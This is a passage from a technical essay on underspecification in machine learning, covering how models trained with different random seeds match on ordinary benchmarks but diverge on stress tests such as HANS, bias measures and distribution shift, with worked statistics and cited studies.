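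The simplest design is a template with one slot. An engineer writes "A ___ is walking", fills the slot with "doctor", "man" or "woman", and compares the outputs. This produces thousands of examples with little effort, but they all have the same structure.

To build a contrast set, people who know the task make small edits to real test examples, usually changing the correct answer. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but not if the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise. Engineers can then count a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right. Random guessing between two labels succeeds on 25% of such pairs and the word-overlap shortcut on none, although both strategies have the same accuracy on the individual examples.

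A behavioural checklist organizes many small tests by ability, such as handling negation, spelling mistakes or names. Some tests edit the input in ways that should leave the model's answer unchanged, and others edit it in ways that should move the answer in a known direction. The checklist resembles the automatic checks that programmers run on software before releasing it.

All these designs require someone to guess which shortcuts a model might use. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. A language model proposes patterns in the training text, and a statistical test keeps those associated with a label. For instance, the word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Such an association doesn't show that a trained classifier uses the word. To find out whether it does, a second language model rewrites sentences to remove the pattern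 but keep their meaning, and the researchers measure whether the classifier's prediction changes. This test confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, a related model, which didn't rely on the contradiction patterns that BERT used. The method depends on the edits preserving meaning, which a third language model checks.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

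On 9,815 MNLI examples held out from training, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, so exactly one of them was right on at most 6.9%. This limits the standard deviation from sampling noise to at most 0.19 points, so the best and worst of 100 equally good runs could differ by about 0.9 points by chance. The observed gap of 1.2 points is only slightly larger, so the runs were close to equally accurate.

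In the half of HANS where the shortcut fails, the runs differed widely on some types of sentence pair. The table shows five of the most variable types and two of the most stable, with invented examples of each.

| Type | Example (the premise does not entail the hypothesis) | Lowest | Highest | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swap | The nurse thanked the pilot. → The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
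| Prepositional phrase | The nurse by the pilot saw the cooks. → The cooks saw the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the cook saw. → The pilot saw the cook. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | The nurse saw the pilot and the cook. → The pilot saw the cook. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | Unless the nurse slept, the pilot sang. → The nurse slept. | 14% | 70% | 41% | 12 points |
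| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot. → The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Disjunction | The nurse slept, or the pilot sang. → The pilot sang. | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1 point |

With 1,000 pairs of each type, sampling noise contributes at most 1.6 points to a standard deviation, so it can't explain spreads of 12 to 18 points. On subject–object swaps, the best run got 66.2% right and the worst got none.

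When the premise was passive, all 100 runs got at least 99% right if it entailed the hypothesis and at most 4% right if it did not. Because every run fails this way, the failure looks structural, whereas the failure on subject–object swaps looks like underspecification. An average over all of HANS would mix the two kinds of failure.

The size of the spread is partly due to the templates. All the swaps have the same structure, so if a run's predicted probabilities on these swaps are close to the decision threshold, a small shift can change hundreds of answers. The test accurately measures how each run handles these short, regular sentences, but two runs that differ by 60 points on them might differ much less on longer newspaper sentences.

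Even so, the spread changes how to read results from a single run. The BERT model in the original HANS experiment scored 0% on swaps, the bottom of the range across the 100 runs. With a different seed, the experiment might have shown BERT getting most swaps right.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many points with equally low error, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. They propose using models with stronger built-in preferences for the right kind of rule, or training data that cover more grammatical constructions. The length of training also matters. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) used the usual three passes through MNLI, but notes that training for more than ten significantly improves BERT's accuracy on HANS.

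### Repeating the pretraining as well

All 100 of those runs started from the same pretrained BERT. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy on the ordinary test ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on the training genres and from 83.8% to 84.7% on others.

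The researchers then tested the 100 models on HANS and on a suite that Naik and colleagues published in 2018. The suite modifies sentence pairs, for example by adding spelling errors or a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true". The models' scores varied far more on most of these tests than on the ordinary ones.

The table shows how much of the variation came from the pretraining seed, calculated from the published $F$ statistics with the formula for nested designs. The last column gives the rank correlation between each stress test and ordinary accuracy. For the Naik tests that come in two versions, the figures are for text from the training genres.

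| Test | Share of variance from the pretraining seed | Rank correlation with ordinary accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 3% | – |
| Spelling errors | 55% | 0.40 (0.21 to 0.56) |
| Negation | 48% | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.36) |
| Antonyms | 42% | 0.05 (−0.16 to 0.26) |
| Numerical reasoning | 36% | 0.18 (−0.03 to 0.38) |
| Word overlap | 31% | 0.08 (−0.13 to 0.28) |
| Length mismatch | 16% | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.50) |
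| HANS | 16% | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |

The shares are rough estimates because they come from only five pretraining seeds, but the pretraining seed clearly affects some behaviours much more than others. An engineer who downloads one pretrained model and varies only the fine-tuning seed would see most of the variation on HANS, but only about half of it on spelling errors and negation.

Counting both versions of each Naik test, only 3 of the 12 stress tests had a rank correlation whose interval excluded zero. Two of these were the spelling tests, where a correlation is plausible because the examples are ordinary sentence pairs with typing errors.

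Good results on one stress test also gave little indication of results on another. The correlation between a test's versions for familiar and unfamiliar genres was 0.8 for antonyms and spelling, but only 0.3 for length mismatch. The negation and word-overlap tests correlated at 0.4 to 0.5, perhaps because both add a meaningless phrase. Most other pairs had weaker correlations, and those between HANS and the other tests ranged from −0.1 to 0.2. HANS had a correlation of only 0.2 with the Naik word-overlap test, although both are meant to detect reliance on the same shortcut.

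### Gender and occupation

D'Amour and colleagues also used one-word swaps to test whether a model's judgments follow gender stereotypes about jobs. Their first task was sentence similarity, in which the model scores how close two sentences are in meaning. For a job $j$, let $s(\text{woman}, j)$ be the similarity score for a sentence about a woman and the same sentence about someone with that job, and define $s(\text{man}, j)$ in the same way. The gap is

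$$\Delta_j = s(\text{woman}, j) - s(\text{man}, j)$$

If a model gives "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" a similarity score of 0.55, but gives "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking" 0.70, the gap for doctors is −0.15. The researchers calculated this gap for many jobs and correlated it with the percentage of women in each job in US labour statistics. A high correlation means the model's similarity scores follow the real gender balance of occupations, which is irrelevant to how similar the sentences are.

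The second task was pronoun resolution, where the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. One is identified by occupation, and the rest of the sentence determines the answer. The gap for this task is the change in the probability that the pronoun refers to the person identified by occupation when "he" becomes "she". The table gives the ranges across the same five pretrainings and 20 fine-tunings, with each model fine-tuned for pronoun resolution.

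| Task | Ordinary performance | Correlation with occupational statistics | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Pronoun resolution | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.08 |

In earlier research, correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of pronoun model, so changing only the seeds produced about as wide a range as changing the type of model. By the formula used for the stress tests, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in the gender correlation on sentence similarity and 26% on pronoun resolution.

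These correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the job statistics, not how large the gaps are. A model whose gaps were all below 0.001 could have a correlation of 0.7 and hardly ever give a different answer because of gender. The researchers also examined the similarity scores themselves across 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained copy. The main pattern of disagreement accounted for 22% of the variation. Models at one extreme of this pattern treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "mechanic", almost as contradictions, while models at the other extreme did not.

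StereoSet tests pretrained models before any fine-tuning. Each item pairs a text with one completion that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The overall score rewards models that reject the nonsensical completion and show no preference between the other two. Scores for the five pretrained copies of BERT spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

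The five copies' scores differed more within single categories, such as religion or profession, than they did overall. D'Amour and colleagues take this as a sign that models can have similar overall scores and still encode different stereotypes. Some of the extra spread may be sampling noise, since each category has fewer items than the full test.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Scores on three gender benchmarks varied widely between seeds, but the researchers suggest that this reflects unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written items, more than real differences in bias. They didn't test this explanation directly, for example by comparing scores on two halves of the items, as Le and Cao did with their test images.

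Different bias tests may also measure different things. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares 16 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On StereoSet, 12 of the 16 preferred the gender stereotype and none preferred the opposite. On WinoGender, another set of templates about jobs, six leaned towards men and four towards women. The models ranked differently on the two tests, with a correlation of 0.38 (p = 0.15). Training runs with similar scores on one bias test therefore may not be equally biased.

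### Repeated fine-tuning of larger models

Current language models are far larger than BERT, which dates from 2018, but they can still use the word-overlap shortcut. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in a condition labelled "Prompt", scored 91.7% on MNLI and 70.6% on HANS. It scored 98.9% on the half of HANS where the shortcut works and 42.3% on the half where it fails. The 42.3% is much better than the roughly 15% average of the 100 BERT runs, but still below random guessing.

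Researchers usually repeat only the fine-tuning of such models, often with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of additional ones. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of several models three times, using 128 training examples. The table shows the two largest models after fine-tuning on SNLI, another collection of inference pairs. Each cell gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. PAWS pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Random guessing scores 50% on every test.

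| Test | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary test) | 96.1 (0.1) | 98.0 (0.1) |
| MNLI | 86.0 (3.9) | 84.1 (5.1) |
| HANS | 58.8 (5.6) | 66.7 (2.7) |
| PAWS | 49.7 (4.1) | 69.6 (0.9) |

OPT's ordinary scores, like BERT's, are nearly identical to one another, but its HANS scores vary much more. If OPT, like BERT, gets almost everything right on the half of HANS where the shortcut works, then all its variation comes from the other half, where the standard deviation would be about 11 points. But the spread can also be small. On PAWS, OLMo2's standard deviation was under 1 point, and its average was well above chance.

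OLMo2 beat OPT on HANS by 7.9 points, but the difference is not significant, given a standard error of about 3.6 and only three runs of each model. The experiment also used very little training data, which may make the runs less stable than they would be in a product. Fine-tuning the same two models on MNLI gave ordinary scores with standard deviations of 5.9 and 12.0 points, so those runs were not equally accurate.

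Boglioni and colleagues also measured whether different tests give related results. They scored each model at many points during fine-tuning, subtracted the part of each score that ordinary accuracy predicted, and correlated what was left. The same two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. These correlations are across points in training rather than across seeds, but they are consistent with the weak correlations between stress tests in BERT.

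In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used contrastive tests and found a smaller effect of the seed on human-like biases in reasoning. They fine-tuned OLMo with 7 billion parameters and T5 with 11 billion, using three seeds for each, and measured 32 biases with matched prompts. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the share should be above 74%. The bias score is the normalized difference between the answers.

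On average, these bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The comparison is approximate because bias scores run from −1 to 1 and accuracy from 0 to 1. Some biases, however, were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

The researchers then swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the dataset. The two pretrained models differ in design and data, so this does not show how much a pretraining seed matters, but it suggests that a new fine-tuning seed is unlikely to remove a bias the pretrained model already has.

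In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), all five fine-tuned copies of a model, each trained with a different seed, produced substantially more harmful answers than the original in every setting. The size of the increase depended on the seed. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, after four passes through one dataset, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Choosing the safest of the five copies would reduce the harm slightly but would not restore the original model's safety.

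Other studies report small spreads on broad tests that are not contrastive:

- *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) retrained a detector of AI-written text, based on a model similar to BERT, with five seeds. Average accuracy over the two classes was 92.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, on 53,738 texts from many subjects and text generators.
- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters three times each. In its baseline condition, which used random numbers as training inputs, standard deviations on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming were between 0.3 and 0.8 points.

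These results do not guarantee stability on a narrower test. The 100 BERT runs also looked alike on MNLI. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that, even on an ordinary benchmark, variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

Larger models may be less sensitive to the pretraining seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word or word fragment. Late in training, the predictions of larger models moved closer together again, but those of smaller models did not. Models agreed sooner on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. A contrastive test with unusual names or technical terms may therefore find differences between seeds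 that a test with common words would miss.

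## Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Ordinary accuracy barely predicted how the 100 BERT runs would do on HANS, or how the 1,000 polygenic scores would do in people of other ancestries. Across models that differ in design, though, it often predicts accuracy under shift very well. Both findings can hold because repeated runs of one pipeline differ so little in ordinary accuracy that those differences have almost no predictive value.

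### The accuracy line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary test data. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The line lay below the diagonal of equal accuracy, so the models did worse under shift, but their ordinary accuracy closely predicted how much worse. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that the line explains.

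| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also collected like the original | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new camera traps | 66 pretrained | 0.881 |
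| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new camera traps | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The researchers fitted the line on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale spreads out accuracies near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The line fits much better on this scale than on plain percentages.

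Changing a model's size, regularization or optimizer moved it along the line, as did training it for longer or on as little as 1% of the data. An engineer choosing between kinds of model can therefore treat higher ordinary accuracy as good evidence of higher accuracy on shifts like these.

### Why the line doesn't rank training runs

Write $x$ for a model's ordinary accuracy and $y$ for its accuracy under shift, and suppose that $y = a + bx + e$, where $e$ is the model's distance above or below the line. If $x$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_x$ across the models and $e$ has an unrelated standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the correlation between the two accuracies is

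$$\rho = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Suppose ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a wide range of models, the slope $b$ is 1 and the correlation is 0.95. The scatter around the line is then $\sigma_e = 10\sqrt{1/0.95^2 - 1}$, or about 3.3 points. If runs of one pipeline have the same scatter but their ordinary accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.1 point, the correlation is $0.1/\sqrt{0.1^2 + 3.3^2}$, or about 0.03. The correlation is lower because the runs cover a much narrower range of ordinary accuracy, even though they lie as close to the line as before.

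The next table repeats the calculation for three of the fits that Miller and colleagues report. It treats each $R^2$ as if it applied to plain percentages with a spread of 10 points and a slope of 1.

| Shift | $R^2$ | Scatter | Correlation if ordinary accuracy varies by 1 point | By 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 0.5 points | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Later satellite images | 0.984 | 1.3 points | 0.62 | 0.08 |
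| The worked example | 0.90 | 3.3 points | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 | 11.3 points | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Suppose the eye clinic is choosing between two kinds of model that score 85% and 92% on its ordinary photographs. If distances from the line are normally distributed with a scatter of 3.3 points, the higher-scoring model has a 93% chance of also being more accurate under shift. For two runs that score 90.0% and 90.1%, the chance is 51%.

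These figures assume that runs of one pipeline scatter around the line as widely as different kinds of model do. That may be wrong, because runs that share an architecture probably differ less. The 50 ResNet-50 runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on ObjectNet, so with a slope of 1 the correlation could have been about 0.5. On pixelated images their standard deviation was 2.4 points, and the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.05. The scatter has to be measured separately for each pipeline and each shift.

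Much of the 0.1 point also comes from luck with the test images, as it did in Jordan's experiment with 60,000 copies of one network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found an exception after short training, when copies that did well on one half of the test images tended to do well on the other. Even without luck with the test images, ordinary accuracy would predict little. Given the corrected spreads for Jordan's ImageNet classifiers and a slope of 1, the correlation between a run's true accuracies on ordinary images and on drawings could not exceed 0.034/0.257, or 0.13.

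### Shifts that scatter models

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of the data. Each example has $d$ features and belongs to one of two classes, whose averages are $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Within a class, every feature varies by $\sigma$. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights $\theta$, adds them up, and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. On the probit scale, the classifier's new accuracy is

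$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier, and the second is the scatter. A random direction in $d$ dimensions overlaps with any fixed direction by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the scatter shrinks as the number of features grows. With $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$, a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to about 87.5% under the shift. The scatter adds or subtracts about 1 point with 100 features and about 0.03 points with 100,000.

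Two of the assumptions here often fail. One is that the shift changes the variation of every feature by the same factor. Suppose classifier A relies on a feature whose class averages are 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1, and classifier B relies on a feature whose averages are 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are right 97.7% of the time, so an ordinary test would not tell them apart. If a noisier sensor then adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features, A's accuracy falls to 96.3% and B's to 65%.

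Miller and colleagues checked this explanation on CIFAR-10. When they added equally strong, independent noise to every pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variation between models. When the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, it explained 93%.

The other assumption is that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with the particular model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* examines what happens without it, using a simplified neural network called a random-feature model:

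$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\top} g(Wx)$$

The weights $W$ are random and never change, $g$ is a fixed function, and training adjusts only $\theta$. When there are more units than training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the data perfectly, and the pipeline takes the smallest. As the numbers of examples, units and input features grow together, two models with independent random $W$ reach the same ordinary error, but their predictions are about as unrelated as that error allows. For either model, adding a particular small vector to every input roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. Simulations with 80 input features matched the calculation.

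A linear version shows how this can happen. Suppose the two models' errors on an input $x$ are $u_1 \cdot x$ and $u_2 \cdot x$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same length $r$ and are at right angles. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, both models have a mean squared error of $r^2$. Now add a vector of length $s$ along $u_1$ to every input. The first model's mean squared error becomes $r^2(1 + s^2)$, which is three times as large when $s = \sqrt{2}$. The second model's error does not change, because $u_2$ is at right angles to the added vector. An input with 80 such features has a typical length of about 8.9, so a shift of length $\sqrt{2}$ is about 16% as long as the input. With 10,000 features, it would be about 1.4% as long.

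This is a worst case, since the shift is aimed at one model. With 80 features, a vector of the same length in a random direction would raise either model's error by about 2.5% on average. A new camera changes all its images in a few consistent ways, and the model from one training run may happen to be sensitive to them even though they weren't chosen to target it. The theory shows that this can happen when models have equal ordinary error, but not how often it does.

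Among the real datasets that Miller and colleagues tested, the Camelyon17 lymph node slides departed furthest from the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. Models with about 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. The range stayed wide even after the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strongly altering the training images narrowed the range, but pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relation between the two accuracies.

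They also suspected that patches from the same slide or hospital are too alike to count as independent examples. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, they built a test set from a few photographs and many altered copies of them, and accuracy under shift varied much more than when they built the training set that way. Part of the spread at a new hospital may therefore be sampling noise that the usual formulas leave out because they assume every patch is independent.

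### Changes during fine-tuning

Pretraining on other data can also put a model above the line. Researchers call a model's height above the line its effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images followed the same line as networks trained from scratch. Those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different line, perhaps because ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the camera traps do. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 photographs without fine-tuning also left the usual line and lost less accuracy on the new photographs.

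Concurrent work that Miller and colleagues cite followed pretrained models through fine-tuning and found that the models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness. Suppose accuracy under shift is usually 10 points below ordinary accuracy. A pretrained model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 78% under shift is 8 points above that prediction. If fine-tuning raises the scores to 95% and 87%, the model is only 2 points above it. Its accuracy under shift has still improved, but by 9 points rather than the 15 that the rise in its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

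Sometimes accuracy under shift falls as ordinary accuracy rises. This would happen if a model gained its last few points of ordinary accuracy by relying on something like the surgical ink in the skin photographs. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this pattern and argues that earlier studies missed it because they sampled too narrow a range of models. The pattern was clearer with a training method designed to produce diverse models, and clearer with some pretraining seeds than with others.

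Pooling results from different models can hide an inverse relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. Suppose that, between two epochs, one model goes from 80% to 84% on ordinary data and from 60% to 57% under shift. Another goes from 90% to 94% on ordinary data and from 70% to 67% under shift. Each model gets worse under shift as its ordinary accuracy improves, but the correlation across all four points is +0.78. The paper therefore recommends analysing each model's epochs separately. An engineer who keeps the epoch with the best ordinary accuracy would choose the version of each model that does worse under shift.

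### 278 models that differ only in the pretraining seed

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, isolated the effect of the pretraining seed in an artificial world. They used the map positions of 5,175 cities to generate statements, such as the distance between two cities. Each city appeared only as a code, without its coordinates, so a model had to work out the map from the statements. They pretrained 278 copies of a small transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, to predict the statements character by character. The copies differed only in starting weights and data order.

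They then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, to give the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The generalization test mixed the two groups. An answer within 10° counted as correct, so guessing would succeed 6% of the time, and always giving the most common angle would succeed 10% of the time.

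All 278 copies had final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 62 copies scored above 20.5%, the researchers' threshold for evidence of generalization. Each copy's accuracy is its best score at any point in fine-tuning, which somewhat overstates the performance of all of them.

The ordinary measures predicted generalization to some extent, but they were little use for choosing a run. Pretraining loss had a correlation of −0.41 with generalization (17% of the variance), and accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind had a correlation of 0.51 (26%). Fifteen of the 278 copies generalized well, scoring at least 30%, so a random tenth of the copies would be expected to contain one or two of them. The tenth with the lowest loss contained two. The median copy was 89% accurate on new examples of the familiar kind, and copies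 that never generalized did as well on them as copies that did.

Small differences in loss don't explain the range either. The researchers rewound 266 copies to the point where their loss first reached 0.96 and fine-tuned them from there. Generalization still ranged from 8% to 45%.

The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pretraining seed. Across 43 randomly chosen copies with ten fine-tuning seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance, more than in any of the BERT stress tests. When the researchers combined the starting weights of ten copies with the data orders of the others, a copy's original score predicted neither how its weights would do with other data orders nor how its data order would do with other weights. An engineer therefore could not have expected to do better by reusing only the starting weights or only the data order from a high-scoring copy.

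Yang and Park attribute the differences to the internal representation, the pattern of numbers that the network computes for each city. They tested this by changing the representation directly. Giving the network the true coordinates throughout training raised generalization from 17% to 90%. Giving each city the coordinates of another city left it at 17%. This experiment used a slightly different setup, so its scores are comparable only with one another.

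They also copied representations between models. They continued pretraining a weak copy while penalizing any difference between its representation and that of a strong copy, the teacher, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the weak copy to imitate the teacher's outputs instead. The table includes a model whose pretraining data never linked the Americas to the rest of the world.

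| Treatment | Weak copy 1 | Weak copy 2 | Model without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Imitating the teacher's outputs | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Imitating the teacher's representation | 28% | 27% | 32% |

Models can therefore give nearly the same outputs and still differ in what they will learn later. The transfer was only partial, reaching 28% compared with the 90% possible with the true coordinates. The copy that generalized best was also not necessarily the best teacher. In a test with 274 teachers, the recipient's score tended to rise with the teacher's score in a version of fine-tuning that restricted changes to the representation (correlation 0.70). In a smaller test with 29 teachers, it did not rise with the teacher's score in ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21).

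That restriction also made ordinary accuracy more informative, because weak copies could no longer fit the familiar examples by reshaping their representations. Accuracy on those examples ranged more widely, from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with generalization rose to 0.67.

It is still unclear which property of a representation matters. The geometric summaries that Yang and Park tried had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalization. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) had more success comparing models' representations with one another. All three of its measures of dissimilarity correlated with accuracy under shift.

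The researchers checked part of the result on Pythia, a family of public language models, using ten copies with 160 million parameters and ten with 410 million. They taught the models invented facts about which city each person lives in and which country each city is in, then asked which country a person lives in, using people for whom that question never appeared in the training data. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller copies and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones, much less than the sevenfold range in the artificial world. Training the weakest small model to imitate a strong copy's representation raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%, while keeping it close to its own original representation gave 26%.

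With the larger models, transfer from layers near the output beat that control in 22 of 24 combinations of settings. But the researchers chose these settings after a first trial, with earlier layers and heavier penalties, had shown no benefit. The Pythia results support the claim that representations can carry an advantage from one model to another, but they provide little evidence about how often pretraining seeds produce large differences in full-size language models.

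### Benchmarks with little extra spread

In other benchmarks, a shift barely increases the differences between runs. WILDS, the benchmark that includes the Camelyon17 slides and the satellite and wildlife images, reports the spread across runs of its standard models on eight datasets. The average standard deviation is 2.6 points under shift and 2.0 in-distribution, though averaging the figures in the published table gives 2.2 and 2.1. Most of this variation comes from the slides and a dataset on estimating poverty from satellite images. The other six datasets average 0.9 points in both conditions.

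The researchers suggest two reasons. Most of the training sets cover many cameras, hospitals or regions, which leaves less room for solutions that work in only one of them. The researchers also selected models using a shifted validation set, so their pipeline already included a kind of stress test.

However, the comparison leaves out two datasets scored on the users or groups that the model serves worst. On one of these, which tests whether models can identify toxic online comments, overall accuracy varied by 0.1 point between runs, while accuracy for the worst-served group varied by 3.6 points. The researchers excluded these datasets because results for small groups are naturally noisier, but stratified tests are meant to find such differences. Even if accuracy varies equally in both conditions, the same runs may not do best in both. For some datasets, the in-distribution figures come from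 separately trained models, so the scores can't be matched run by run.

On tabular data, such as survey answers and hospital records, ordinary accuracy correlates strongly overall with accuracy under shift. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 types of model on 15 yes-or-no tasks, including predicting hospital readmission and loan repayment, and found a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. Ordinary accuracy and the change in how common each answer was together explained about 99% of the variance in accuracy under shift.

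A change in how common each answer is can lower accuracy even if the model behaves the same. Suppose a model detects 40% of people with a disease and correctly clears 95% of the others. It is right 84% of the time if 20% of people have the disease, but only 67.5% of the time if 50% have it. This is a structural failure, because every run with those rates would lose the same 16.5 points.

TableShift compares tuned models of different types, so its trend doesn't show how much two runs of the same type would differ in accuracy under shift. Differences that matter could also remain with an $R^2$ of 99%. If accuracy under shift had a standard deviation of 12 points across tasks and models, the unexplained 1% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 1.2 points, several times the usual difference in ordinary accuracy between seeds.

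### When to expect the two accuracies to come apart

Ordinary accuracy reliably predicts which of two candidates will do better under shift only when the gap in their ordinary accuracy is large compared with the scatter around the line relating the two accuracies. If the distances from the line are normally distributed and the slope is 1, the candidate with higher ordinary accuracy also does better under shift with 90% probability when the gap is about 1.8 times the scatter. For a scatter of 3.3 points, that is a gap of 6 points, which is common between architectures and rare between seeds. On data collected almost exactly like the training set, where the scatter may be only 0.5 points, a gap of 1 point is enough.

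The scatter is likely to be wide if the training data come from a few similar sources, such as one camera or three hospitals, and the shift changes something that is nearly constant across those sources. It also tends to be wide when the candidates were pretrained on different data or some were fine-tuned for longer. Training data from many sites should narrow it. Random alterations to the training images should also narrow it if, as intended, they leave models fewer ways to use features that barely vary in the training set.

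Runs may also split into two groups, which a standard deviation describes badly. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned image networks to judge whether two objects are the same, using five seeds for each setup. The seeds changed only how the training examples were divided into batches. In the two setups that generalized best, most seeds gave high accuracy on all three shifted tests, but one seed in the first and two in the second did substantially worse on all three. An engineer who trained one or two models with either setup could easily have seen only high-accuracy runs.

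## How many training runs to test

The number of training runs to test depends on what the engineer wants to find out. Two can be enough to show that a pipeline is underspecified, if their stress-test scores differ by far more than sampling noise would explain. No number of runs with similar scores can prove that a pipeline isn't underspecified, but each extra run makes it less likely that the engineer has missed a large difference.

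### Measuring the spread

A standard deviation calculated from a few runs is only a rough estimate of the run-to-run spread. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores from $n$ runs and $\sigma$ the true value. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ is

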